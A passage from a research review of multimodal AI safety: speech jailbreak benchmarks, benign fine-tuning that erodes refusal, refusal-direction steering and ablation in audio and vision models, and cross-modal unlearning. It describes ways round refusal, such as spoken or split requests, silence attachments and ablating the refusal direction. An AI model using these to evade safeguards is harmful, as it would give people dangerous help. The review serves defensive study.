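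Other studies fall between these two. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 246 plain harmful requests and found an average attack success rate of 21.5% in speech and 17.0% in text. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap in Qwen2-Audio, which gave harmful answers to written questions 7% of the time and to spoken questions 28% of the time.

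The gap persists in newer models. For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) had volunteers record harmful and stereotyped statements in five languages and tested eight current models. With spoken input, 10 to 44% of answers were unsafe or "controversial" (borderline). For Voxtral, an open model, attaching a recording of silence or noise to a written request raised this rate by up to 20 percentage points, much as a blank picture weakened refusal in early vision-language models.

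### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models explains much of the difference between the two studies. Qwen3-Omni, the only model that both Wang's and Savoldi's groups tested, did well in both. It refused 98% of the spoken requests in Wang's study and gave fully unsafe answers to only 3.4% of all requests in Savoldi's. The poor results in *RedVox* came mostly from other open models, such as Voxtral and Phi-4-Multimodal.

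Newer models tend to be safer. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen-Audio gave harmful answers to 57% of harmful spoken questions, twice the rate of its successor. But age doesn't fully explain the differences, because DiVA lost almost no safety in 2024 and Gemini-1.5-Pro gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of Yang and colleagues' spoken questions.

The form of the request also matters. Two of the older studies tested Qwen2-Audio and got opposite results. Chen and colleagues put the whole request in the recording and found no loss of refusal. Yang and colleagues paired a spoken question with a written instruction asking for detailed steps, and the rate of harmful answers rose fourfold, to 28%. The rate was 11% when the question was written and came with a similar instruction, so the instruction explains only a small part of the rise. The rest may come from having to combine a spoken question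 with a written instruction, though the two studies also used different questions and scored the answers differently.

*RedVox* splits its spoken requests in the same way. For example, a volunteer says that they want to buy an unregistered firearm, and the question of how to do it appears in writing. The text version keeps the whole request together, so some of the gap that Savoldi and colleagues attribute to speech could come from the split. They left out fully spoken requests because earlier work had found that models understand them less well.

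A model that misunderstands speech can seem safer or less safe than it is, depending on how its answers are scored. Peng and colleagues found that SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave fewer harmful answers in speech than in text, and attributed this to the models' poor grasp of audio. Chen and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so their test would count an irrelevant answer as a failure to refuse. Savoldi and colleagues put such answers in a separate category, "safe by accident", which made up 9.9% of the answers from GPT-realtime-2, the safest model in their study.

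Models that understand speech poorly can refuse harmful requests at very different rates. DiVA and LLaMA-Omni both scored close to chance on spoken multiple-choice science questions, but one refused nearly every harmful request and the other refused about a ninth of them.

Synthetic speech can't be the main reason Wang and colleagues found no gap, because Chen, Yang and Peng's groups also used it and still found gaps. It might explain part of the difference from *RedVox*, which used human voices, since a clear synthetic voice reading a written prompt is close to text and might make transfer look too easy. Wang and colleagues' refusal rates also describe only speech that is easy to understand, because they discarded any clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong, including 9.2% of clips in African English accents.

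The average rate of unsafe answers also depends on the mix of harms and languages in the test. Nearly a third of the *RedVox* items are stereotypes, which drew the most controversial answers, and unsafe answers were about twice as common in the other four languages as in English. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal assistants, reports that Gemini-3-Flash's rate of unsafe answers to spoken requests was 28 percentage points below its average for physical harms and 17 points above it for psychological harms. A test mainly about violent crimes would therefore make the model look much safer than one about emotional abuse.

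Developers have published little evidence that could answer this question. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 38 speech models and found that only 11 had a documented safety evaluation that named the languages tested.

### Secrets, speakers and surroundings

Wang and colleagues found that private information was much less protected in speech than in text. Their tests included requests to repeat, reformat, check or save credentials such as card numbers and passwords. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed the credential in 24% of cases in text, 78% in clean speech and 81% in speech with varied voices and background noise. For sensitive facts such as a person's health, disclosure rose from 8% in text to 37% in clean speech.

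Only the two Gemini models showed this loss. Kimi-Audio, MiMo-Audio and Qwen3-Omni disclosed credentials slightly less often in clean speech than in text, but the rate was above 60% in both, so they had little protection to carry over. The test is strict because it counts any repetition of the credential as a leak, even when the user has just supplied it and asked for it in another format.

Mishearing alone does not explain why the Gemini models disclosed the secret. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Flash whether clean English recordings contained secret information, it answered correctly 98% of the time, yet it disclosed the credential in 89% of the matching requests.

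The second half of *VoxSafeBench* uses requests whose words are harmless, such as a child asking how to use a power drill or someone with slurred speech asking for directions to drive home. Before each request, the researchers reminded the model that the speaker, the delivery and the background might matter. They gave credit only if the answer mentioned the relevant cue and then warned the user, declined or redirected.

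GPT-4o-Audio answered all of the children's requests as if an adult had asked. Gemini-3-Pro took account of the child's voice in 40% of cases and of slurred speech in 76%. When other people could be heard in the background of a sensitive conversation, Gemini-3-Pro warned the user or held back 94% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-4o-Audio.

Two further tests help separate failing to hear a cue from failing to act on it. When asked directly, Qwen3-Omni correctly identified whether the speaker was a child or an adult 90% of the time, but it took the child into account in only 0.5% of its ordinary answers. Adding the text "The speaker is a child" to the request raised Gemini-3-Pro's rate of appropriate answers from 40% to 85%. Gemini-3-Pro could recognize a child's voice and respond appropriately to a child, but it often failed to adjust its answer based on the voice alone.

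Other failures have different causes. Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio rarely recognised the child's voice. When the speaker was angry, stating the anger in writing raised Gemini-3-Pro's share of appropriate answers only from 16% to 32%, so the model had apparently not learned from its text training to calm the speaker down first.

Synthetic speech does not seem to have caused these results. When three adults re-recorded the material for four of the tests (anger, a child in the background, unsafe background sounds and eavesdroppers), average scores changed by at most 3.2 points. They did not re-record the material for children's own voices, slurred speech or plain refusal.

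### Harmless training can weaken spoken refusal

A model that refuses harmful spoken requests may stop refusing them after a user fine-tunes it for an ordinary task. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three audio models on harmless questions and answers. They froze the audio encoder and trained only small matrices added to the language backbone, so any loss of refusal had to come from changes to the backbone.

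Their main dataset contained 6,083 factual questions recorded by speakers from 11 English accent regions. They transcribed the questions and converted each one into a vector $b_i$ that represents its meaning. They did the same for a set of harmful requests, giving vectors $h_j$, and measured the distance from each harmless question to the nearest harmful request:

$$d_i = \min_j\,\bigl(1-\cos(b_i,h_j)\bigr).$$

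They then trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75% of the questions. Even the closest ones were harmless, such as which organisation the September 11 attackers belonged to.

The researchers ran the training twice for Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, once with the recordings and once with transcripts of the same questions. Both times they tested each model on 520 harmful requests in synthetic speech. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after training on the closest 25% of questions.

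| Model | Before | After audio training | After text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 9.4 | 16.4 |

Audio training weakened refusal in both Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. Text training strengthened refusal in Audio Flamingo 3 but weakened it in Qwen2.5-Omni, more than audio training did. The text results are examples of effect transfer, since training on written questions changed how each model responded to speech.

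The third model, Kimi-Audio, gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time before audio training and 87% after. Its training software requires audio, so there is no comparison with text training. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the same training recordings, the rate of harmful answers fell to 1%, so the damage depends heavily on details of the data.

The models still worked in general. In the versions that Roh and colleagues checked, accuracy on spoken reasoning questions fell by about 4 points in Audio Flamingo 3 and 5 in Kimi-Audio, and rose slightly in Qwen2.5-Omni.

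### Can the connection to the backbone explain the difference?

Roh and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each model connects audio to its language backbone. Audio Flamingo 3 passes the encoder's output through a two-layer projector. In their account, the projector compresses audio into a region of activation space far from the one where safety training on text taught the model to refuse. Later training on audio weakens refusal in a region that safety training hardly covered, while later training on text does not affect that region. Qwen2.5-Omni has no such projector, so speech and text occupy overlapping regions, and later training on either can disrupt refusal of both.

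Roh and colleagues looked for supporting evidence inside the models by computing a refusal direction from each original model and measuring how far activations pointed along it after training. In Audio Flamingo 3, this value at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 after audio training on the closest 25% of questions, but stayed near its original level after text training. That fits the change in behaviour. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell from about 310 to 37 after audio training and 42 after text training. Roh and colleagues describe the text effect as deeper, but at this setting the value fell slightly more after audio training, even though text training produced more harmful answers.

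The Qwen2.5-Omni measurement is also fragile because the original model complied with only one of the 520 requests. Its refusal direction is therefore the average of 519 activations minus a single activation, and it includes whatever was peculiar to that one request.

The explanation accounts for only part of the pattern. Separate regions would explain why text training did not harm spoken refusal in Audio Flamingo 3, but not why it made refusal stronger. The harm to Qwen2.5-Omni is consistent with overlapping regions, though overlap doesn't obviously explain why text training did more harm than audio. Roh and colleagues attribute this difference to text entering where the model first learned to refuse, yet they give the same reason for why text training was harmless in Audio Flamingo 3.

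Results from two models can show that the relative effect of text and audio training varies between models, but not that the connection to the backbone is the reason. Both backbones derive from Qwen2.5-7B, which makes the models easier to compare, but they had different training histories and began with very different rates of harmful answers. Roh and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Omni with a learning rate five times as high as Audio Flamingo 3's and added matrices to a different set of layers. Comparing audio with text within each model is fair because the settings were the same, but Audio Flamingo 3's gentler settings might be enough to explain why text training did no damage to it. The result for Qwen2.5-Omni may not generalize either, since audio training on two other harmless datasets left its rate of harmful answers below 2%.

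Developers can limit the damage without knowing its cause. After training on the 25% of questions least similar to harmful requests, Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers 3% of the time, lower than before training, although Qwen2.5-Omni's rate still rose to 5%. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests worked better, cutting harmful answers on the 520 requests to below 1% in badly affected versions of all three models. The training had therefore not destroyed their ability to refuse.

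## Can a refusal direction found in text act on images, video and speech?

A refusal direction computed from text can make vision-language models refuse many more unsafe images and videos. In some models it also makes them refuse most harmless images, unless the method first subtracts what all images have in common. The clearest evidence for speech comes from one model, in which a direction found in text affects the tendency to refuse spoken requests about as much as a direction found in speech does. Researchers know less about cases where only the picture gives a reason to refuse.

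### Images look like refused requests

D'Incà and colleagues' method, MARS (modality-agnostic refusal steering), computes a refusal direction in the usual way from 100 malicious written instructions and 100 ordinary ones. It leaves out malicious instructions that the model answers and ordinary ones that it refuses.

Their first experiment used this direction, $\hat r$, in the simplest way, while the model captioned an image:

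$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r.$$

This moves the activation further towards refusal if $h\cdot\hat r$ is positive and further away if it is negative. The method should therefore not cause refusals of harmless images, but at layer 10 of Gemma 3 it made the model refuse 96.4% of them. Raising $\alpha$ made the model refuse more unsafe images, but also more safe ones.

The cause was a component that all images share, which happens to point towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues took the average cosine similarity between $\hat r$ and the activations for unsafe images, and subtracted the same average for safe images. In Gemma 3 the difference was close to zero, so $\hat r$ barely separated the two groups. The difference was also small in Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5.

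MARS estimates the shared component from randomly coloured images, which the model processes as pictures but which show nothing. It subtracts their mean activation $\mu$ from each activation $h$ to get the centred activation $h_c = h - \mu$. After centring, the direction separated unsafe from safe images much better in all three models, although neither the direction nor $\mu$ had been computed from unsafe images. Liu and colleagues used a blank picture for a similar purpose in their correction for early vision-language models.

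The two-dimensional example from the start of the report shows why this works. An offset of 2 in the first coordinate moved a harmless photograph from (1, 1), the average for answered requests, to (3, 1), the average for refused ones. The same offset would move a mildly harmful picture from (2.5, 1) to (4.5, 1). Both pictures then have a large positive first coordinate, so amplifying it pushes both towards refusal.

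Suppose the coloured images average (4, 1), which is the offset plus the midpoint between answered and refused requests. Subtracting this average moves the harmless photograph to (−1, 0) and the harmful picture to (0.5, 0), so the sign of the first coordinate now separates them.

### Deciding when to steer, and how far

MARS uses that sign as a gate. It computes

$$s = \max(0,\; h_c\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r,$$

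which is zero whenever the centred activation points away from refusal. It then sets the size of the step from the distance to the nearer of two landmarks, the centred text averages $\mu_{\text{ans}}$ for answered requests and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for refused ones:

$$\rho = \min\bigl(\lVert h_c-\mu_{\text{ans}}\rVert,\; \lVert h_c-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert\bigr), \qquad h' = h + \frac{\rho}{\lVert s\rVert+\varepsilon}\,s.$$

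The small number $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero. Because $s$ always points along $\hat r$, the second formula amounts to adding $\rho\,\hat r$ whenever the gate is open. MARS steers when the picture resembles a refused request strongly enough, by an amount that depends on the distance rather than on the strength of the resemblance.

In the example, the centred text averages are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The harmless photograph has a negative first coordinate, so MARS leaves it unchanged. The harmful picture at (0.5, 0) is 0.5 away from the refused average, so MARS moves it by 0.5, exactly onto that average. In a real model, much of the distance comes from coordinates unrelated to refusal, so the step can carry the activation well past the refused average.

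MARS also picks a layer without using unsafe images. It scores each layer on text alone, checking whether a second set of prompts gives a similar direction, whether the two averages classify new prompts correctly, and how far safe prompts lie from the boundary. When every layer was steered instead, InternVL 3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 36.5% to 18.0%, and Gemma 3 refused fewer than 1% of unsafe images.

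### Results on images and video

In the image test, models were asked to caption 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. The video test paired unsafe videos with innocent-sounding requests. The table gives the percentage of requests refused before and after steering.

| Model | Safe images | Unsafe images | Unsafe videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | not tested |
| Molmo2 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 28.8 → 69.2 |
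| InternVL 3.5 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 4.7 → 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 28.8 → 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 26.2 → 78.2 |

Qwen3-VL's gain of 59.4 points is the largest on video, and it required no video data. However, the test contained no harmless videos, so it can't show how much of the gain came from a general reluctance to answer questions about videos. The low rates on safe images make such reluctance less likely for Qwen3-VL but do not rule it out. InternVL 3.5 improved greatly on images but hardly at all on video. One possible reason is that MARS estimates the offset from still images, and videos may shift this model's activations differently.

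Without centring, the method was unusable in some models, because Molmo2 refused 99% of safe images and InternVL 3.5 refused 64%. Centring mattered less for Qwen3-VL, which refused 98% of unsafe images and 15% of safe ones without it. The shared component is easy to estimate, since eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128.

Steering barely changed accuracy on MMMU and MMMU-Pro in four models. In Qwen3.5, however, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro. Testing over-refusal only on captions would have missed this drop, because the model refused almost no safe images in that test.

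D'Incà and colleagues varied the layer, the centring and the gate, but they never replaced $\hat r$ with a random direction of the same length. The gate provides some of the evidence that this test would have given. It uses a direction learned from text to decide which pictures to act on, and opening it was far more useful for unsafe pictures than for safe ones. That part of the result can't come from a push that merely disrupts the model.

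The method also worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had little safety training. The model refused only 33 of the 100 malicious instructions, so its refusal direction came from 33 examples. Steering still raised its refusal rate on unsafe images by 28 points.

### What training on pictures adds

Training on unsafe images does not always make a method better. D'Incà and colleagues compared MARS with SASA, which trains a safety classifier on multimodal data. With SASA, Gemma 3 refused 90% of unsafe images, twice as many as with MARS, but also 71% of safe ones. Qwen3-VL with SASA refused only 20% of unsafe images.

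*Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSteer, which detects harm and responds to it in separate steps. AutoSteer first selects the layer where the differences between matched safe and toxic examples point most consistently in the same direction. It then trains a small network at that layer to estimate the probability that an input is toxic. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, AutoSteer makes a refusal more likely by applying a trained change to the vectors from which the model computes word probabilities.

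When the harm was only in the image, AutoSteer cut the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-OV from 70.6% to zero. On Chameleon, a model that represents images and text as tokens in one sequence, it cut the rate only from 52.0% to 43.7%. Applying AutoSteer's change to every input, whether or not the detector flagged it, lowered Chameleon's rate to 29.3%. The detector was therefore responsible for much of the weaker result on Chameleon, and Wu and colleagues found no layer in that model where a detector worked well on purely visual harm.

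Detectors at early layers of LLaVA-OV did well on toxic text, with or without a toxic image, but failed when the image was the only source of harm. Only the detectors at layers 16 and 20 worked in all three cases. Several layers would therefore pass a text-only test but miss harm that appears only in an image. MARS selected layers 22 to 26 in its five models, which is consistent with the LLaVA-OV result, though the models are different.

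Extra training on toxic images, which MARS does without, also helped AutoSteer achieve its perfect score on LLaVA-OV. Wu and colleagues trained the refusal component for that model on 3,000 of these images in addition to their main training set.

### Steering models that hear speech

The first attempts to reuse the method in speech made models less safe. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) converted harmful questions to synthetic speech and had a language model write a similar harmless version of each. For example, a question about faking a bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. They used 100 pairs to compute steering vectors and 250 others for testing.

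They computed two vectors from the spoken questions. The first runs from harmful to safe speech, and the second runs from harmful questions that the model answered to harmful questions that it refused:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = \mu_{\text{safe}}-\mu_{\text{harm}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu_{\text{refused}}-\mu_{\text{answered}}.$$

Adding either vector raised the attack success rate in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio. SARSteer instead appends a written sentence, "I cannot assist with that," to each harmful spoken question. It takes the average activation with the sentence and subtracts the average without it. The audio is the same in both, so the difference should mostly reflect the refusal.

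This vector $v$ may also contain features that matter for harmless questions. SARSteer therefore applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the activations for 100 safe spoken questions. It collects the top ten directions as the columns of a matrix $U$ and removes them from the vector:

$$v_\perp = (I-UU^\top)\,v.$$

SARSteer removes the part of the vector $v$ that lies along the main direction in which safe activations vary. If $v$ is (3, 4) and that direction is (0, 1), it keeps $v_\perp = (3, 0)$. It then adds $0.1\,v_\perp$ to the activations while the model generates its answer. MARS corrects the activation instead of the vector. SARSteer has no gate to limit steering to harmful questions, so it steers harmless ones as well.

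The table gives the percentage of harmful spoken questions that drew a harmful answer.

| Vector added | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Voxtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 15.6 | 42.0 | 7.2 | 34.0 |
| Harmful to safe speech | 84.0 | 72.4 | 58.8 | 62.8 | 50.8 |
| Answered to refused speech | 90.8 | 30.7 | 52.3 | 15.2 | 26.8 |
| SARSteer | 10.8 | 10.0 | 31.2 | 5.2 | 30.0 |

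SARSteer lowered the rate in all five models, but only by a little in Voxtral, where one of the audio vectors did slightly better.

To check for over-refusal, Lin and colleagues averaged the share of harmful questions a model refused with the share of their harmless counterparts it did not refuse. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 50%. SARSteer raised the score from 70% to 80% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61% to 89% in Kimi-Audio. A written safety instruction reduced harmful answers in Qwen2-Audio to 12%, almost as much as SARSteer did, but the model then refused 64% of the harmless questions, which lowered its score to 63%. Leaving the safe directions in the vector gave similar protection but more over-refusal.

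### Where refusal of speech depends on the language backbone

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, removed directions instead of adding them. They gave five audio models 588 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in synthetic speech, computed the difference between the two averages at each layer they tested, and ablated that direction at one layer at a time. They measured the effect on the first token of the answer. Let $R$ be a set of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry", and $C$ a set that typically open a helpful answer, such as "Sure". With $z_t$ the model's score for token $t$, the refusal margin is

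$$G = \log\sum_{t\in R}e^{z_t}-\log\sum_{t\in C}e^{z_t}.$$

A margin of zero means both kinds of opening are equally likely. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the average margin for harmful spoken requests was 6.85, so refusal openings were about 940 times as likely as helpful ones. Ablating the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered the margin by 7.10, to just below zero. The requests came from four categories of harm that Foo and Lee had left out when computing the direction. Ablating random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02.

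The effect was nearly absent at the projector, where audio enters the language backbone. Removing the direction found there changed the margin by 0.013, and removing 16 directions at once changed it by 0.14. The model was using the audio, since setting the encoder's output to zero lowered the margin by 4.7 in a small test. The projector may represent harm in a way too scattered for a few directions to capture. In the other four models, effects were also much larger inside the backbone than at the audio interface.

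Foo and Lee then fed the same requests to Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone as text and computed a second direction. When the input was speech, ablating this text direction had 99% of the effect of ablating the audio direction. When the input was text, ablating the audio direction had 73% of the effect of ablating the text direction.

The first figure is higher than the cosine similarity of 0.76 between the text and audio directions would suggest. If refusal of speech depended only on the component along the audio direction, then by a simple linear calculation, removing the text direction would take away $0.76^2$, or 58%, of that component. The actual effect was almost complete, so the audio direction probably contains some features of speech that have little to do with refusal, and the text direction probably captures something relevant that the audio direction partly misses.

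Every recording in the experiment was a synthetic voice reading a written request word for word. The model may turn the speech into something like an internal transcript and then process it as text. When Foo and Lee paraphrased 47 of the requests so that they shared few words with the originals, the effect was still 75% as large, so shared wording is not the whole explanation. But the experiment did not test requests whose harm depends on something a transcript would leave out, such as the child's voice in *VoxSafeBench*.

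A more serious problem is that Foo and Lee generated the harmless requests from templates, while the harmful ones were natural commands, so the direction may partly separate two styles of writing. When they recomputed it with naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. They also used two groups of harmless requests to compute directions that should be unrelated to harm. These changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but the largest change in eight cases was 1.89, slightly more than the 1.79 from the recomputed harmful direction. Foo and Lee therefore describe the direction as linked to refusal, not as a direction for harmfulness.

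The written answer also often stayed the same when the first token changed. Ablation turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, compared with 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5, although the margin fell by 5.6 to 7.7 in all four. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher margins, which may explain part of the difference. The 0.99 figure describes only the margin, so text and audio directions may not change complete answers equally.

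### Do the two speech studies disagree?

Lin and colleagues concluded that speech activations cannot provide a workable steering direction. However, Foo and Lee extracted a direction from speech that had a large effect on refusal, including in Qwen2.5-Omni, which both groups tested. Much of this apparent conflict comes from a difference in sign.

Foo and Lee subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding their direction to harmless requests raised the refusal margin by 7.24. Lin and colleagues subtract in the opposite order for their first audio vector, so adding it should make a model treat a harmful request as safe and answer it. Harmful answers rose in all five models. In Kimi-Audio, the combined score for harmful and harmless questions improved from 61% to 69%, which would be expected if the vector reduced refusals of both kinds of question. This result suggests that the speech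 vector works and that Lin and colleagues added it in the wrong direction for their purpose.

The second audio vector is harder to dismiss. It points in the correct direction, from answered to refused requests, yet it still increased harmful answers in four of the five models. One possible explanation is that the model refused some questions and answered others because their subjects differed, so the vector mixes refusal with subject matter. SARSteer avoids this by comparing each question with itself. Another possible explanation is that either the answered or the refused group was small.

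Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that in speech no path leads between the harmful and safe groups of activations. They found that harmful and safe speech produced very different activations at every layer, whereas harmful and safe text overlapped in early layers and separated later. On a similarity measure from 0 to 1, harmful and safe text scored 0.67 and harmful and safe speech scored 0.06. But Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly at both layer 8 and layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni, and ablation at layer 16 had about 70 times the effect of ablation at layer 8. The degree of separation between two groups therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a direction between them controls the model.

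SARSteer is also weaker evidence for transfer from text than its description suggests. Lin and colleagues call the vector text-derived because the added refusal is written, but both averages used to compute it come from a model processing a harmful spoken question, so the experiment does not test a vector computed without audio. Foo and Lee did test one, but they only removed it, at a single layer, and mainly measured the effect on the first token. Adding a text-only direction to several speech models and judging their full answers would fill the gap. Running Lin and colleagues' first vector with its sign reversed would be an even easier test.

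### When the picture has to decide

A text direction can strengthen a refusal only if the model connects its input to a reason for refusing, which is sometimes a rule set by the operator. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that should answer questions on permitted subjects and refuse all others. Its method, CR-VLM, appends the word "Sorry" to questions outside the permitted subjects and compares the activations with and without it, much as SARSteer does. A small network then learns to predict the right change to the activations for each input, and a gate leaves them unchanged for permitted questions.

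When biology was the permitted subject, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 95% of questions on other subjects and 0.5% of biology questions. A written instruction in the prompt produced no refusals, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same few hundred examples produced a refusal rate of 54%. The training includes a penalty that keeps the average change for permitted questions at right angles to the average change for forbidden ones. Without this penalty, the model also refused 97% of the biology questions.

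Yang and colleagues argue that steering late text tokens can outweigh the evidence in the image. They therefore measure the shift in activations, $d$, when a forbidden image replaces an allowed one with no question attached. They train the network's own shift, $d'$, to point in the same direction by summing each shift over the examples and minimising $1-\cos(d',d)$. Leaving out this term weakened refusal when they tested images with blank text. This supports their argument, but the main results hardly test it, because the wording of a school question usually reveals its subject.

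A model can also have good reason to refuse when a picture lacks the information needed to answer a question. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* tested three models on 900 such questions. The researchers built a direction for each model from similar questions that it had refused or answered on its own, so the direction came from pictures and text together. Adding it raised the refusal rate in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. Random directions and directions built from shuffled labels produced no clear increase.

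None of the three models refused any of 704 simple requests to describe a picture, with or without steering. But only between 43% and 82% of the new refusals cited missing evidence, depending on the model and instruction, and most of the others gave no clear reason. After steering, models also answered some questions they had previously refused. The direction seems to affect a model's willingness to refuse more than its ability to notice that something is missing.

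The same doubt applies to safety steering, because D'Incà and colleagues counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. Their refusal rates therefore do not distinguish a model that recognised the danger from one that declined for another reason. The difference between safe and unsafe images shows that MARS responds to something related to danger, but not that the model could say what the danger was.

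### Text vectors that improve counting and spatial reasoning

Refusal is convenient to steer because a single word can begin it. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked whether text vectors can also change how a model interprets a picture. They took their vectors from the text models that the multimodal models were built on, before any training on images. To make a vector for counting, they collected 20 sentences, such as one about three apples, averaged the activations at the number words, and subtracted the average for the other words. They did the same for spatial relations, using words such as "on".

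In a demonstration, PaliGemma2-10B received an image of a yellow-orange square, with a text vector for "red" added to the image tokens. The vector came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the text-only backbone. Adding the vector at moderate strength changed the model's most likely answer to orange, and adding it at higher strength changed the answer to red.

On CV-Bench, a test of questions about images, the spatial vector raised the accuracy of Idefics3-8B from 73.3% to 80.7%, and the counting vector raised it from 59.3% to 60.7%. The largest counting gain among the three models was 3.3 points. Each test set had only 150 questions, so the spatial gain for Idefics3-8B amounts to 11 questions and the largest counting gain to five. The best of 30 written instructions changed accuracy by no more than two points in either direction.

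Results on other datasets are stronger evidence, because Gan and colleagues kept the layer and strength they had chosen on CV-Bench and adjusted only which tokens to steer, using a small validation set. An online summary, also titled *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reports that steering raised Idefics3's accuracy at counting simple three-dimensional shapes from 59.8% to 94.0%. Such a large gain suggests that the model could already count the shapes but that something in its usual processing of the question interfered.

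It is less clear that the vectors changed the models' perception of the images. In PaliGemma2-10B, steering the text tokens raised spatial accuracy by 4 points, while steering the image tokens lowered it by 0.7. In PaliGemma2-3B, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with text steering and 2.7 with image steering. The vector may therefore have helped on spatial questions mainly by making the models attend to the relation in the question. The colour experiment is better evidence of an effect on perception, since steering only the image tokens changed the reported colour.

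## Does forgetting taught in one modality reach the other?

Training a model on text to forget something often changes how it answers questions about images, but rarely changes the images it generates. The effect transfers best when the aim is to stop harmful answers. A model trained to forget a fact may stop answering a written question about it but still answer the same question about a picture.

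Success here means effect transfer, since unlearning changes the model itself.

### Unlearning harmful answers from text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) reported an encouraging early result in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. They reasoned that a vision-language model turns every input into vectors for its language backbone, so changing the backbone should affect how the model handles all inputs. They froze the image encoder and projector and trained the backbone on text.

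Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the negative log-probability of answer $y$ to request $x$, which is large when the answer is unlikely. For a harmful request $x_h$, a harmful answer $y_h$, a refusal $y_r$ and a harmless request $x_n$, the training minimises

$$-0.5\,\ell(x_h,y_h)+\ell(x_h,y_r)+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0\,\Vert\,p\,;\,x_n\bigr).$$

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, the second makes the refusal more likely, and the third keeps the new model's predictions $p$ on harmless requests close to the original predictions $p_0$. If the probability of a harmful answer falls from 50% to 5%, $\ell$ rises from 0.69 to 3.00 and the first term falls by 1.15. The first term falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the third is needed to preserve the model's other abilities.

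Chakraborty and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on two benchmarks of image-and-text prompts designed to get past safety training. The table shows the percentage of answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard labeled harmful.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, images and text | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
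| Refusal training, one kind of image | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Refusal training, varied images | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

Unlearning on text alone worked better than unlearning on images and text, and took less than a sixth of the time. Accuracy on questions about ordinary pictures stayed at about 68%, but the score that a model trained to predict human preferences gave to answers to written questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31.

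The experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues is good evidence that broad text data can protect against image-and-text prompts. It doesn't show that text is the better modality for unlearning, because it did not test unlearning on equally broad image data. The images in the multimodal unlearning data were all pictures of written requests. Refusal training hardly worked on the same narrow data, but with varied images it did almost as well as text unlearning on the first benchmark. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the weaker result of multimodal unlearning to the data's limited coverage.

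### Testing both directions

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, used the same loss in both directions on three models that combine images and text differently. LLaVA-1.5 uses a simple projector to place image tokens beside the text tokens. InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 tokens before passing them to the backbone. IDEFICS adds cross-attention layers throughout the backbone, so image information can reach the text at many depths.

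The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard judged harmful, before and after unlearning.

| Model | Trained on text, tested on images | Trained on images, tested on text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8 → 0.4 | 36.1 → 13.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4 → 0.0 | 15.3 → 2.8 |
| IDEFICS | 0.3 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 9.7 |

IDEFICS gave almost no harmful answers on the image test even before unlearning, so its Llama Guard score is little evidence about transfer. But unlearning cut the share of the test's requests it failed to refuse from 93% to zero. Transfer from text to images was therefore strong in all three models, at least on this test.

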